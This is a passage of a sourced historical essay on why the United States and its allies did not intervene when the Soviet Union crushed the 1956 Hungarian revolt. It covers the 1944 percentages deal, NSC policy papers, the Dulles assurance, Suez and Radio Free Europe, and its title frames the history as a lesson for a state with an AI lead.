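# Why the West did not defend Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, and what that implies for a state with an AI lead

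## How Europe was divided before 1956

In November 1956 the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary, and in August 1968 it led an invasion of Czechoslovakia to end a programme of political reform. Both countries belonged to the Soviet bloc and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain, which did, protested both times but did not fight. Historians still disagree about why. Western governments may have kept to an unspoken agreement to leave Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union, they may have feared nuclear war, or they may have had no practical way to help. The reason also matters if a state gains an AI lead, meaning an advantage in AI capability large enough to change what it can do militarily, economically or covertly. Its nuclear-armed rivals might then leave non-nuclear states to face it alone.

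### Terms

A sphere of influence is a region in which one great power limits the choices of weaker states and other great powers mostly keep out. The Caribbean was one in the early twentieth century, when the United States sent marines into several republics there and no European power opposed them. Hast (2012) found in *Beyond the Pejorative*, a dissertation on the term's history, that people use it mostly as a reproach, usually against Russia, and that scholars of international relations have hardly debated what it means. Using the term to describe how a great power behaves does not imply that the power has a right to behave that way.

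The dominant power in such a region may have a free hand, meaning it can coerce a state there without expecting another great power to fight for that state. Rivals can grant a free hand by treaty or by tacit concession, in which they show acceptance through their conduct without a written agreement or public admission. A government that denounces an invasion at the United Nations but moves no troops and soon reopens trade talks with the invader may be making a tacit concession. It may also just be weak, and outside observers may be unable to tell which.

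Extended deterrence is a threat to fight, with nuclear weapons if necessary, to protect another state, as the United States began doing for West Germany in the 1950s. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it because an attacker cannot find and destroy them. Extended deterrence is less credible against an opponent with second-strike capability, because the protector then risks its own cities to defend another state. In 1956 the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach the American mainland, but by 1968 it had hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Its weapons could reach Western Europe in both years.

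### The armies and the percentages

The line through Europe followed the positions of the armies at the end of the Second World War. In May 1945 Soviet troops held Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, eastern Germany, eastern Austria and most of Czechoslovakia. American, British and French troops held western Germany and western Austria, and the Americans also held a strip of western Czechoslovakia around Pilsen. Soviet and American troops left Czechoslovakia by the end of 1945, and the Soviet Union kept no large garrison there until 1968, but its troops stayed in Hungary.

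In 1949, American officials described the result as a line from Lübeck, on the Baltic, to Trieste, on the Adriatic, where the West had stopped the Soviet advance. They did so in NSC 58/2, a National Security Council paper titled *United States Policy Toward the Soviet Satellite States in Eastern Europe*. The president's senior advisers settle foreign and military policy in the Council. "Satellite state" was the usual Western term for an Eastern European state under Soviet control.

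In October 1944, with the armies still moving and Soviet troops already in Romania and Bulgaria, the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, flew to Moscow to bargain with Joseph Stalin over the region. He wrote a list of countries and percentages on a half-sheet of paper and pushed it across the table, and Stalin ticked it with a blue pencil. Churchill described the exchange in his memoirs, and the passage appears in the International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of Churchill, Stalin, and the “Naughty Document”* (2024). The next day the two foreign ministers, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov, haggled over the figures.

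| Country | Churchill's note, 9 October 1944 | Eden's offer, 10 October 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | Soviet Union 90%, others 10% | no new figure |
| Greece | Britain (with the United States) 90%, Soviet Union 10% | no new figure |
| Yugoslavia | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Hungary | 50–50 | Soviet Union 75%, Britain's side 25% |
| Bulgaria | Soviet Union 75%, others 25% | Soviet Union 80%, Britain's side 20% |

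The proposed split of influence changed most for Hungary. According to LSE's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin* (1944), Molotov argued that Hungary bordered on the Soviet Union and that the Red Army was losing men there and would not understand an even split. Eden gave way, hoping for a better share in Bulgaria in return. Fakti (2024), a Bulgarian news site, puts the final Soviet share at 80 per cent in both countries. Churchill accepted the change because he thought a major share of influence naturally fell to the Soviet armies, which were taking control of Hungary (Bideleux and Jeffries, *Introduction*).

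Nobody at the talks defined what a percentage of influence meant. Eden admitted that he knew little about the figures and did not much care about them. He only wanted Britain to have a larger role in Bulgaria than it had in Romania, where it was an observer. Molotov explained that 60/40 in Yugoslavia would mean less Soviet interest on the coast and more in the interior. Some months later, the British ambassador tried interpreting the Yugoslav split as a division of the armed forces, with the Soviet Union responsible for the army and Britain for the navy and air force.

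The status of the bargain was just as uncertain. Churchill later wrote that it covered only immediate wartime arrangements and left the larger questions to a peace conference. The British minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), contain no percentages. They record that the two governments had an equal interest in Hungary and Yugoslavia, and that Moscow had the major interest in Romania and Britain in Greece. They also record that Churchill advised against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. Roosevelt had asked that his ambassador observe the talks and that any decisions remain preliminary. The United States was therefore not a party to the deal, though it later became the only Western power strong enough to challenge the Soviet position.

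Stalin did honour the agreement in Greece, as the International Churchill Society notes. When fighting broke out there in December 1944 between Communist forces and the British-backed government, he did not help the Communists.

The list left out Poland, Czechoslovakia, Albania, Germany and Austria. Churchill and Stalin dealt with Poland separately. Churchill called it the most tiresome question and accepted that he could do little for a country the Soviet army already occupied. Germany and Austria were matters for all the occupying powers. Czechoslovakia's government in exile in London had signed its own treaty of alliance with Moscow in 1943. Of the two countries the Soviet Union later invaded, only Hungary had been part of a private Anglo-Soviet bargain.

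### Yalta and the two alliances

Four months later, in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in the Crimea and signed a public document that implied the opposite. In the Declaration on Liberated Europe, they promised to help the freed countries form broadly representative temporary governments, which would hold free elections as early as possible. They agreed on a similar formula for Poland, which the British official history, *British Foreign Policy WW2*, calls an "apparent compromise". The declaration had no means of enforcement. If something went wrong, the three governments would consult, but only if all three agreed that consultation was necessary.

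Hungary held a free election in November 1945, in which the Smallholders' Party took 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17. The Soviet occupation authorities still insisted on a coalition, in which the Communists got the interior ministry and with it the police. By 1949 the ballot had a single list. In Czechoslovakia the Communists won 38 per cent in a largely free vote in 1946, and seized full power in February 1948 with no Soviet garrison in the country. The Polish Communists rigged the election of 1947. The Yalta agreement had promised free elections in Eastern Europe, and American officials cited it for years as an agreement that Moscow had broken, though people often remember it as the West signing the region away.

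Both sides then formed alliances. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. West Germany joined in May 1955. Days later the Soviet Union and seven Eastern European states, including Hungary and Czechoslovakia, signed the Warsaw Pact. In a draft policy paper, the US National Security Council (1956) described the pact as a counter to NATO that extended the control Moscow already had over its allies' armies. NATO's promise covered only its members, and no Western government had undertaken to defend anyone else.

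### Liberation, and the first test in East Berlin

The Republican Party campaigned partly on Eastern Europe in the American election of 1952. Its candidate, Dwight Eisenhower, and his adviser John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, attacked the policy of containment, which aimed to block further Soviet expansion but did nothing for the people already under Soviet rule. The Republicans promised to liberate them. The Hungarian historian Bekes, in *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, treats this promise as more propaganda than policy. Eisenhower intended liberation by peaceful means, which in practice meant words and, at most, political pressure.

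In 1949, before the slogan existed, Truman's officials had secretly decided to work to reduce and eventually end Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and to encourage other Communist leaders to break with Moscow as Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia had done in 1948. Accounts differ in emphasis on how much unrest Washington wanted. Unredacted's *CIA Tries to Roll Back History of Eisenhower's Rollback Doctrine* (2017), a commentary on a Defense Department history, presents the policy from 1949 to 1956 as a continuous effort to encourage unrest. The history itself, Landa's *Almost Successful Recipe* (2012), is more guarded. It says Washington wanted enough disaffection to loosen the satellites' ties to Moscow but not enough to bring on violence and reprisals. It quotes James Conant, the American high commissioner in Germany, who said in 1953 that the aim in East Germany was to keep the pot simmering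 without letting it boil.

Building workers in East Berlin stopped work on 16 June 1953 over an order to produce more for the same pay. By the next day, strikes and demonstrations had spread to hundreds of East German towns, and some of the crowds demanded free elections. Soviet tanks cleared the streets, and several dozen people died. American, British and French troops stationed nearby in West Berlin stayed in their own sectors. The most visible American response was to provide several million food parcels, which East Germans crossed into West Berlin to collect that summer.

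According to a History News Network report on Landa's study, CIA director Allen Dulles, the secretary of state's brother, thought that civilians in a modern totalitarian state could not rise against tanks and artillery, and that revolutions now happened at the top.

### NSC 174

Six months after the East Berlin rising, the National Security Council's planners put a new policy before the president, *United States Policy toward the Soviet Satellites in Eastern Europe* (1953), numbered NSC 174. With East Berlin in mind, they noted that the satellite governments might be unable to hold down their own people without Soviet troops. They also thought it highly probable that Moscow would send troops against any revolt that threatened a government it controlled, except perhaps in Albania, which was cut off from the rest of the bloc. In April 1953 the Soviet Union already had 538,000 army personnel,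 24,000 security troops and 2,400 aircraft in the satellites and its Austrian zone.

In the study attached to the paper, the staff first considered force. They judged that an attempt to free the satellites by military action, or by arming a revolution, would "in all probability start a global war", with Albania again the possible exception, and that the United States would probably have to fight without the full support of its allies. The staff also rejected the opposite course, accepting Soviet control for an indefinite period and perhaps negotiating on that basis. They objected that this would abandon the principle of self-determination and give up a means of weakening Soviet power. They added that the Kremlin probably wanted the West to accept the satellite regimes.

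The remaining option was a broad middle course of diplomacy, broadcasting, economic pressure and covert work. American agencies were to encourage passive resistance, spread disaffection in the satellite armies and police, and exploit quarrels inside the Communist parties. They were to avoid any "incitement to premature revolt" and any commitment about when or how the United States would act. The staff knew this would be hard to carry out, and wrote of a shifting line between keeping up people's morale and issuing "invitations to suicide".

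NSC 174 also provided for help to "national communist" movements, meaning Communists who wanted to run their own country without orders from Moscow. The planners did not expect one to take power soon. Yugoslavia's Tito had come out of the war with an army and a security service loyal to him, his country had no border with the Soviet Union, and the West could supply him along its long coast. The bloc's leaders, apart from Albania's, owed their positions to the Red Army. NSC 174 concluded that no major satellite could leave the bloc without Soviet consent or a war.

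The British government was more willing than the American government to say openly what it would accept. In May 1953 Churchill, prime minister again, called for a summit meeting in a speech to the House of Commons. In Bekes's reading, he acknowledged that the Soviet Union was entitled to a security zone in Eastern Europe. American policy did not allow such a statement. NSC 174 committed the United States to show by words and deeds that it regarded Soviet control as neither right nor permanent.

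### The Austrian settlement

In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw from one country, Austria. The four Allies had occupied Austria in separate zones since the war, though it had a single elected government. In April 1955 Austrian leaders promised in Moscow that Austria would adopt Swiss-style neutrality. On 15 May the occupying powers and Austria signed the State Treaty, which restored Austrian independence and forbade union with Germany. The treaty contains no pledge of neutrality. The Austrian parliament adopted neutrality on 26 October, after the foreign troops had left, through a constitutional law that bars Austria from joining military alliances or permitting foreign bases. Austria kept its army, elections and market economy.

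People later proposed Austrian-style neutrality for neighboring Hungary, but the two cases differed. The Soviet Union and the Western powers had each occupied part of Austria and both withdrew, so neither gained the territory the other left. Only Moscow would have lost from Hungarian neutrality, and Hungary, unlike Austria, had a Communist government and belonged to the Warsaw Pact.

The settlement also removed a legal basis for keeping Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania. The 1947 peace treaties with those countries had allowed the troops to stay to guard the supply lines to the Soviet zone in Austria, which no longer existed. The Soviet Union and its allies already had a new framework for military cooperation, having signed the Warsaw Pact on 14 May, one day before the State Treaty. American planners judged in 1956 that the withdrawal from Austria had changed the Soviet military position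 in Europe little, if at all.

The Austrian settlement raised hopes for the summit that the American, British, French and Soviet leaders held at Geneva in July 1955. Eden, by then prime minister, had prepared a security plan built around German reunification. Bekes argues that it would in effect have confirmed the existing order in the rest of Europe. The Americans could not accept such a concession, even in principle, and the West German government opposed the plan, so Eden never formally presented it. The American guidelines for the summit, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, warned against any step that even appeared to abandon the aim of independence for the satellites. But the Western powers could not get the satellites' independence onto the agenda, and American planners admitted a year later that this failure had lowered the satellite peoples' hopes and their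 will to resist.

### NSC 5608/1

In February 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin in a speech to a party congress. The Soviet government had already made peace with Tito and now spoke of "different roads to socialism". In response, the US National Security Council's staff drafted a revised policy, NSC 5608. They still judged Soviet control of the satellites to be firm, and knew of no underground group in any of them that could sustain organised resistance. But they saw a growing split in most of the Communist parties there, between members content with close Soviet control and "national Communists". They thought this split, together with the confusion Khrushchev had caused, gave the United States more influence than before.

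The plan that followed was gradual. An annex to the draft, summarised in the National Security Council (1956) file, called for "encouraging evolutionary change". As Bekes summarises the reasoning, full independence was out of reach for the near future, so the first step should be a national communist government, which the United States would support. This fell far short of the free elections promised at Yalta, and even further short of what a voter in 1952 might have understood by liberation.

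When the Council met on 12 July 1956, much of the recorded argument concerned surplus food. The minutes of the National Security Council (1956) show the Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, objecting that Congress would never allow gifts of American farm produce to Communist states. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, objected that better-fed satellites would be more stable and militarily stronger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already found the paper militarily acceptable. The Council adopted it with small changes and moved its most sensitive passages into an appendix for a few readers. Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 5608/1, on 18 July.

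The annex also covered Radio Free Europe, the American station that broadcast to the Soviet satellite states with secret CIA funding. The station was to avoid inciting a premature revolt while keeping up its listeners' faith that freedom would one day return. Those listeners had heard about liberation since 1952, but the papers that limited it to peaceful means and gradual change were Top Secret.

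## Hungary 1956: what Washington and its allies considered and ruled out

On the afternoon of 23 October 1956, students marched through Budapest in support of Poland, where a new Communist leader had just withstood pressure from Moscow. By night the crowds had toppled the city's giant statue of Stalin and were fighting security police outside the radio building, some with weapons Hungarian soldiers had given them. The party leader, Ernő Gerő, asked for Soviet help, and Soviet tanks entered the capital before dawn. The party also brought back Imre Nagy as prime minister. Nagy, a Communist, had held the office from 1953 to 1955 and lost it after trying to soften Stalinist rule.

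The revolt caught Washington unprepared. The policy Eisenhower had approved in July, NSC 5608/1, assumed slow change led by national Communists. The American legation in Budapest had no minister, only a chargé d'affaires, and Eisenhower was campaigning for re-election, with the vote due on 6 November. On the evening of 24 October his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, telephoned Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, about taking Hungary to the Security Council. Dulles worried that people would later say Washington had slept through the great moment when Hungarians were ready to die.

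The next day gunfire killed dozens of unarmed demonstrators in front of parliament, and Eisenhower issued a statement deploring the Soviet intervention. Early in the crisis he also turned down a recommendation to call a special meeting of the National Security Council. Ronald Landa, the historian who had studied American policy before the revolt, criticised him for this in a second study for the Pentagon's historical office, writing that Eisenhower "let the matter slide" and so took the urgency out of the government's response (quoted in National Security Archive, 2017).

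### Eisenhower's fear of a losing Kremlin

The Council held a regular meeting on 26 October, from 9 to 10:42 a.m. according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Polish Crisis and the Hungarian Rebellion, October 20–November 3, 1956*. By then the revolt had spread beyond Budapest, and revolutionary councils were taking over provincial towns. Eisenhower asked whether Soviet leaders might resort to extreme measures, even global war, if they saw their position in the satellites collapsing. He was thinking of Hitler, who in his view had known from February 1945 that he was beaten, but had fought on and pulled Europe down with him.

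Eisenhower feared that American intervention might start a war, and also that the Hungarians might bring one on by winning, even if the United States did nothing. In January he had noted in his diary a briefing on a hypothetical Soviet attack later that year. In that scenario, the American economy would collapse almost completely and about 65 per cent of the population would need medical care. The United States had far more bombs and bombers than the Soviet Union, but on these estimates that advantage would not have prevented this damage.

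Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, suggested lowering the danger by getting an assurance to the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, that freedom for the satellites would not threaten Soviet security and that the West would not exploit it to attack. Eisenhower was doubtful at first because he did not believe that the Soviet leaders really feared a Western invasion.

### The assurance in Dallas

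Stassen tried again that afternoon with Dulles. He proposed telling the Russians, through diplomats or Tito, that the United States would accept Austrian-style neutrality for the satellites. Dulles (1956), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, recorded his worry that the Russians could publicise a private approach and make the revolutionaries think Washington was dealing with Moscow behind their backs. He also doubted that the United States should appear to commit these countries to neutrality on the Austrian model. He promised only to think about another way of getting the idea across.

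Eisenhower had meanwhile come to agree with Stassen, and he and Dulles spoke by telephone twice that evening. They settled on a passage for Dulles's speech to the Dallas Council on World Affairs the next day, 27 October. Dulles told his audience that the United States had no ulterior purpose in wanting the satellites to be independent. "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies," he said. He also offered economic help to governments that broke with Moscow, without requiring them to give up communism.

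Stassen had in mind the outline of a settlement in which Moscow would let the satellites go and the West would agree to leave them neutral. Dulles kept only the reassurance about American intentions, which gave the Kremlin nothing to negotiate over. He did not say that the United States would stand aside if Soviet troops crushed the revolt, but he did not include a warning in the passage either.

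The administration made sure that Moscow noticed. Lodge repeated the passage in the Security Council on 28 October. On the State Department's instructions, Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, passed it to Zhukov and to Vyacheslav Molotov, a senior member of the Soviet leadership, on 30 October. On 31 October Eisenhower said in a broadcast to the nation that the United States did not see new governments in Eastern Europe as potential military allies and could not pursue the region's freedom by force.

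Bohlen had been trying all week, mostly at diplomatic receptions, to find out what the Soviet Union intended. On 29 October Zhukov told him that the troops would leave Budapest when the Hungarian government asked or order returned, and that a general withdrawal from Hungary was a matter for the Warsaw Pact. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records Bohlen's view that Zhukov's account was a mixture of untruths, half-truths and perhaps some fact. Zhukov asked what NATO would do if a member government called for help in similar circumstances. Bohlen answered that NATO had no provision for using foreign troops in a member's internal affairs, and Zhukov replied that the Warsaw Pact existed to protect socialist governments from any threat. Bohlen concluded that Nagy's announcement of a Soviet withdrawal from Budapest was a trick to make the insurgents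 stop shooting.

Bohlen heard a different account a day later, at a Kremlin reception on the evening of 30 October. Zhukov told him flatly that the order to leave Budapest had already gone out, with an impatient gesture that Bohlen took to mean "let them deal with it themselves". Bohlen (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, added that the Soviet leaders looked glummer than the day before and that only events would show whether the statement was true. Washington had no better source than Bohlen, a well-informed ambassador with direct access to the defence minister, yet he read Soviet intentions in two opposite ways within about 24 hours.

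On 31 October the Council's planners finished a draft policy on Poland and Hungary. It would have given American officials a standing instruction to press for a Soviet withdrawal while assuring Moscow that the United States did not regard the satellites as potential allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected because they did not want the United States to bind itself in advance over countries that might soon be free to choose their own alliances. Their objection came too late to matter much, since Dulles had given the assurance publicly four days earlier and Eisenhower repeated it that evening.

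NATO officials faced the same problem in deciding what, if anything, the alliance should say. Alberico Casardi, an Italian diplomat on its senior staff, argued that ruling out intervention would free Moscow to do as it liked, while hinting at it would harden Moscow's position, because Moscow would then be defending its own security as well as a Communist government. Silence avoided both problems only as long as Moscow remained unsure what the West would do, and that uncertainty was harder to sustain because NATO was making no visible preparations to intervene.

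### The military options

In his memoirs Eisenhower wrote that he still wondered what he would have recommended if Hungary had been accessible by sea or through willing allies' territory. But Hungary is landlocked, and in 1956 it bordered only neutral Austria, Communist Yugoslavia and three members of the Warsaw Pact, including the Soviet Union. Britain and France could not have joined an expedition because their available forces were on their way to Egypt. Eisenhower concluded that sending American troops alone through neutral or hostile territory would have meant general war.

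Arming the rebels looked easier. William Colby, later the CIA's director, wrote that its covert operations chief, Frank Wisner, and his staff had arms, radios and aircraft ready for just this kind of uprising and wanted to use them. The CIA's internal histories suggest that it had much less to work with. Its only Hungarian-speaking officer in Budapest spent nearly all his time on his cover job at the legation. On 28 October headquarters told its people in the field to only collect information, and the next day it forbade them to send in American weapons. Eisenhower did not reverse that decision.

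Arms would also have reached the fighters slowly, if at all. The rebels were already getting rifles and machine guns from Hungarian soldiers and police depots, but they lacked artillery, armour and an air force. A shipment large enough to matter would have had to cross Austria, which had promised neutrality only a year before and had Soviet troops just over its eastern border. Smaller deliveries would have given Moscow evidence for its charge that foreigners were behind the revolt. Zhukov was already telling Bohlen that the insurgents had American rifles, though he conceded they were probably Second World War stocks smuggled in from Austria.

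Some officials considered moving American troops in Europe as a warning. The United States had about a quarter of a million soldiers in West Germany, and an alert or a movement towards the Czechoslovak border would have occupied Soviet attention without any troops crossing the border. Washington ordered neither over Hungary. A visible movement would have contradicted the assurance Dulles had just given, and if Eisenhower was right about the mood in the Kremlin, it might have provoked the desperate reaction he feared. It would also have been a bluff, because there was no plan to use the troops once they had moved.

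Under another proposal, the United States would withdraw part of its forces from Western Europe if Soviet forces left Eastern Europe. The Council's planners thought the idea worth studying, but Washington made no such offer to Moscow while Nagy was in power. West Germany had only begun to recruit an army that year, and its defence depended on the troops the Americans would have withdrawn. Those troops would also have gone home across an ocean, while the Soviet forces would have moved only a few hundred kilometres.

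Robert Amory, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, made the most extreme suggestion. He favoured launching, or at least threatening, a limited nuclear strike on the Soviet army's supply and reinforcement routes into Hungary. The main railway ran from Soviet Ukraine, so even a narrowly aimed attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and perhaps struck Soviet territory. Nothing came of the idea. According to the National Security Archive, Landa defends Eisenhower on this point because the president was concerned about setting off a nuclear war by accident.

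Byrne (2002), introducing a collection of documents on the revolt, finds that Eisenhower had decided, with support from internal studies, that he could do little for the rebels without risking global war. Byrne adds that Eisenhower was unwilling even to jeopardise relations with Moscow, which had been improving since Stalin's death. If so, fear of war and lack of means only partly explain his restraint. He might, for instance, have threatened to cancel exchanges and negotiations with Moscow if it attacked again. The administration did not try this before 4 November, though the United States had little to lose by it.

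### Suez and the United Nations

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government and French investors held most of its shares. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed on a response at Sèvres, near Paris, on 24 October, the day Soviet tanks entered Budapest. Israel would attack across the Sinai desert, and Britain and France would then seize the canal while posing as peacemakers. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields two days later. The three governments had not told Eisenhower, and he was furious.

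Moscow assumed that Washington had known about the Israeli attack on Egypt in advance. On 30 October, Molotov interrupted Bohlen's talk with Zhukov to ask about the Middle East. He said he was convinced that the Americans were in league with Britain and France and could have prevented the attack. In fact, the United States brought a resolution against Israel to the Security Council that day, and Britain and France vetoed it. Washington spent the following week working against its two main allies, and the Soviet Union voted with it.

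News from Hungary, meanwhile, seemed good. On 31 October *Pravda* published a Soviet government declaration that promised more equal relations with the satellites and offered to negotiate about Soviet troops in Hungary. Soviet units were leaving Budapest. When the National Security Council met the next morning, Allen Dulles called events in Hungary a miracle. He had doubted that civilians could defeat tanks, and they appeared to have done it. Eisenhower then set aside the draft policy on Poland and Hungary, telling the Council that he wanted to discuss the Middle East instead.

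John Foster Dulles also thought on 1 November, with some reason, that the Hungarian problem had largely settled itself. Nagy had brought non-Communist parties into the government and announced a return to multi-party politics. The Soviet Union had publicly declared that it would negotiate, and both Zhukov's remark to Bohlen and the tanks' departure were consistent with that. The Suez crisis, meanwhile, was quickly getting worse and threatened to break up NATO. Dulles did not know that the Soviet leaders had reversed themselves on 31 October and decided to invade. Fresh Soviet troops were already crossing into eastern Hungary, and reports of them reached the West during 1 November.

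Nagy protested to the Soviet ambassador about the new troops. That evening he announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact and becoming neutral, and he asked the United Nations and the four great powers to help defend its neutrality. This was close to the Austrian status that Stassen had wanted to offer six days earlier, but now a Hungarian government was asking for it. None of the Western powers recognised or guaranteed Hungary's neutrality. The American government responded with aid, as it had after the East Berlin rising in 1953. On 2 November Eisenhower offered $20 million in food and other relief.

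The United Nations dealt with the two crises side by side and at very different speeds.

| Step | Egypt | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council first takes up the fighting | 30 October | 28 October |
| Veto | Britain and France, 30 October | Soviet Union, 4 November |
| Council calls an emergency session of the General Assembly | 31 October | 4 November |
| Assembly demands a halt and a withdrawal | 2 November | 4 November |
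| Result | Ceasefire on the night of 6–7 November; British and French troops gone by 22 December | Soviet attack continued; Hungary admitted no UN observers |

The United States, Britain and France acted together at first, signing a joint letter on 27 October that put Hungary before the UN Security Council. That letter was still the agenda item at the Council's *754th Meeting* (1956) on 4 November. After the attack on Egypt, Britain and France pressed to move Hungary to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto and where a debate on Soviet conduct would draw attention away from their own, but the Americans held back. Dulles told Lodge on 2 November that it would be a mockery for the two allies to denounce the Soviet Union while their bombs were falling on Egypt.

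The Security Council took up Hungary again on 2 November, after a gap of five days. On 3 November the Soviet delegate told it that talks on a troop withdrawal were under way in Budapest, and the Council adjourned without voting. Lodge thought a pause of a day or two might help the Hungarians. The talks were real, but that night Soviet security officers arrested the Hungarian defence minister, Pál Maléter, at the Soviet base where he was negotiating.

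For a few days Hungary had a government that wanted the United Nations present and could have admitted observers. If the General Assembly had voted on 1 or 2 November, some observers might have reached Budapest, though the resolution would not have sent soldiers to stop Soviet tanks. By the time the Assembly did vote, Hungary no longer had a government that would let observers in. It is impossible to know whether a handful of foreign officials in Budapest would have made the Soviet leaders hesitate.

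In the Egyptian crisis, the United States could use economic pressure. Britain depended on Washington to support its currency and replace the oil it lost when the canal closed, and it gave way within days. American officials then turned to repairing the damage. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that Europe's oil supply was the first item on 8 November, four days after the Soviet attack on Budapest. When the meeting turned to Hungary, Eisenhower called it a bitter pill and asked what the United States could do that would be constructive. He doubted that breaking off diplomatic relations would achieve anything, because the Soviets would not care.

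### The second attack and its toll

Soviet forces attacked at 4:15 a.m. on 4 November. At 5:20 Nagy told the country by radio that Hungarian troops were fighting and that the government was in place. A few hours later he took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy. The Soviets had secretly flown János Kádár, a minister in Nagy's government, to Moscow and back, and he formed a rival government under their protection. The main fighting in Budapest was over within a week, though strikes continued into the winter. Western radio stations picked up the last appeals for help from Hungarian transmitters.

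In New York the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution before dawn. The General Assembly met that afternoon and voted 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions, to call on the Soviet Union to stop its attack and withdraw. Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that he was "inexpressibly shocked" and urged him to withdraw the troops at once. *Message to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1956) contains appeals to humanity, peace and the United Nations Charter, but no mention of any consequence if Bulganin refused. Dulles, who had gone into hospital the day before for an operation that revealed cancer, had no part in the letter.

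Bulganin answered on 5 November by proposing that American and Soviet forces act together to stop the fighting in Egypt, which the White House called unthinkable. He also asked Britain and France how they would feel if a stronger state attacked them with rockets. Eisenhower was trying to force both allies out of Egypt, but he took the threat to them seriously and told aides that the United States would strike back with everything it had if the Soviets attacked them. NATO's supreme commander, General Alfred Gruenther, said publicly the following week that a Soviet missile attack on the allies would bring the destruction of the Soviet Union. In the same few days, the Americans threatened nuclear war to defend allies who had deceived them, while sending a protest note on behalf of Hungary, which had asked for their help but had no treaty with them.

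About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting of October and November, and some 20,000 were wounded. The Soviet army lost roughly 700 men. Around 200,000 people fled, most across the Austrian border, and the United States took in more than 30,000. Kádár's courts later executed more than 200 people for their part in the revolt, and his police interned thousands more. Higher figures circulated for years. In 1959 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Hungarian Catholic Church, wrote to Eisenhower of 25,000 dead and 5,000 executed. Mindszenty had lived as a refugee in the American legation since 4 November 1956. His letter appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Operations Coordinating Board Report* (1959).

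Nagy left the Yugoslav embassy on 22 November after Kádár and the Soviets promised him safe passage. Soviet security officers arrested him at once and took him to Romania, and a Hungarian court later had him hanged.

NATO's foreign ministers met in Paris in December. According to the meeting record (NATO, 1956), the chairman proposed discussing the Middle East first and Eastern Europe second. Halvard Lange of Norway told his colleagues that Hungary had shown the Soviet regime to be as ruthless as ever when it felt threatened, and apparently impervious to world opinion. World opinion was the main instrument Western governments had used.

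### Did the broadcasts mislead the rebels?

After the revolt, many Hungarians believed that the Americans had encouraged them to fight and then abandoned them. They blamed the Republicans' talk of liberation since 1952 and Radio Free Europe's Hungarian broadcasts from Munich. Byrne accepts much of the criticism of the broadcasts. He writes that they sometimes became much more aggressive, encouraged the rebels to believe that Western support was imminent, and even gave tactical advice on fighting Soviet troops.

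The station's own review, which its political adviser William Griffith completed on 5 December 1956, cites programmes that suggested foreign help might come. In late October a military commentator explained how to organise resistance and implied that foreign help would follow if the fighters set up a central command. On 4 November, with Soviet tanks already in Budapest, another programme quoted a British newspaper report that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians held out for three or four days. The announcer added that Western capitals expected some practical sign of sympathy at any hour. Griffith counted programmes like these as exceptions among several hundred.

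Better supervision might have stopped them. The CIA tried to steer the station, and the Wilson Center's *Proposed Interim Policy Guidance Free Europe Committee Draft* lists guidance that the agency's International Operations Division issued on 25 October. But exiles wrote and read the Hungarian programmes, and few of their American superiors could follow the Hungarian as it was broadcast. By early December, the Wilson Center notes, CIA officials were rethinking the roles of the station and the committee that ran it. An inquiry by the government of West Germany, where the station operated, found that the station had not promised armed help but had broadcast remarks that listeners could misread.

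Landa blames Hungarians' false hope that Western soldiers would come chiefly on the United Nations' decision to send an emergency force to the Middle East, and less on liberation rhetoric or the radio. If the UN could send troops to Egypt, it could presumably send them to Hungary. This may well explain what people hoped for during the last days of fighting, but it cannot explain much of what came before. The rebels had taken up arms ten days before Canada first proposed such a force on 2 November, and the Assembly asked for a plan only after the second Soviet attack had begun.

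Radio Free Europe did not start the revolt either. The students marched because of Poland and their own grievances, and the shooting began at Budapest's radio building within hours, before any station abroad could have organised it. Radio Free Europe probably did harm by prolonging resistance that had no chance after 4 November, though nobody can say how many people fought on because of its broadcasts. Until late in the crisis, the exiles at the station also urged listeners not to support Nagy, whom they distrusted as Moscow's man. This weakened the one politician who might have reached a settlement. NSC 5608/1 had called for American support of national Communists like him.

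Charles Gati, a historian who left Hungary after the revolt, gave a lecture rejecting the traditional view that the Soviet intervention was inevitable. According to the Daily Bruin (2006), UCLA's student newspaper, he blamed the incompetence of the revolution's leaders and the apathy of the American government. "Apathy" fits the decision to drop Hungary from the Council's agenda on 1 November and the failure to answer Nagy's appeal. It fits Dulles and Eisenhower less well on 26 October, when they spent much of the day working out how to make a Soviet retreat safer, although they wrongly assumed that week that the retreat was already happening.

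### Force in the policy papers of 1958 and 1959

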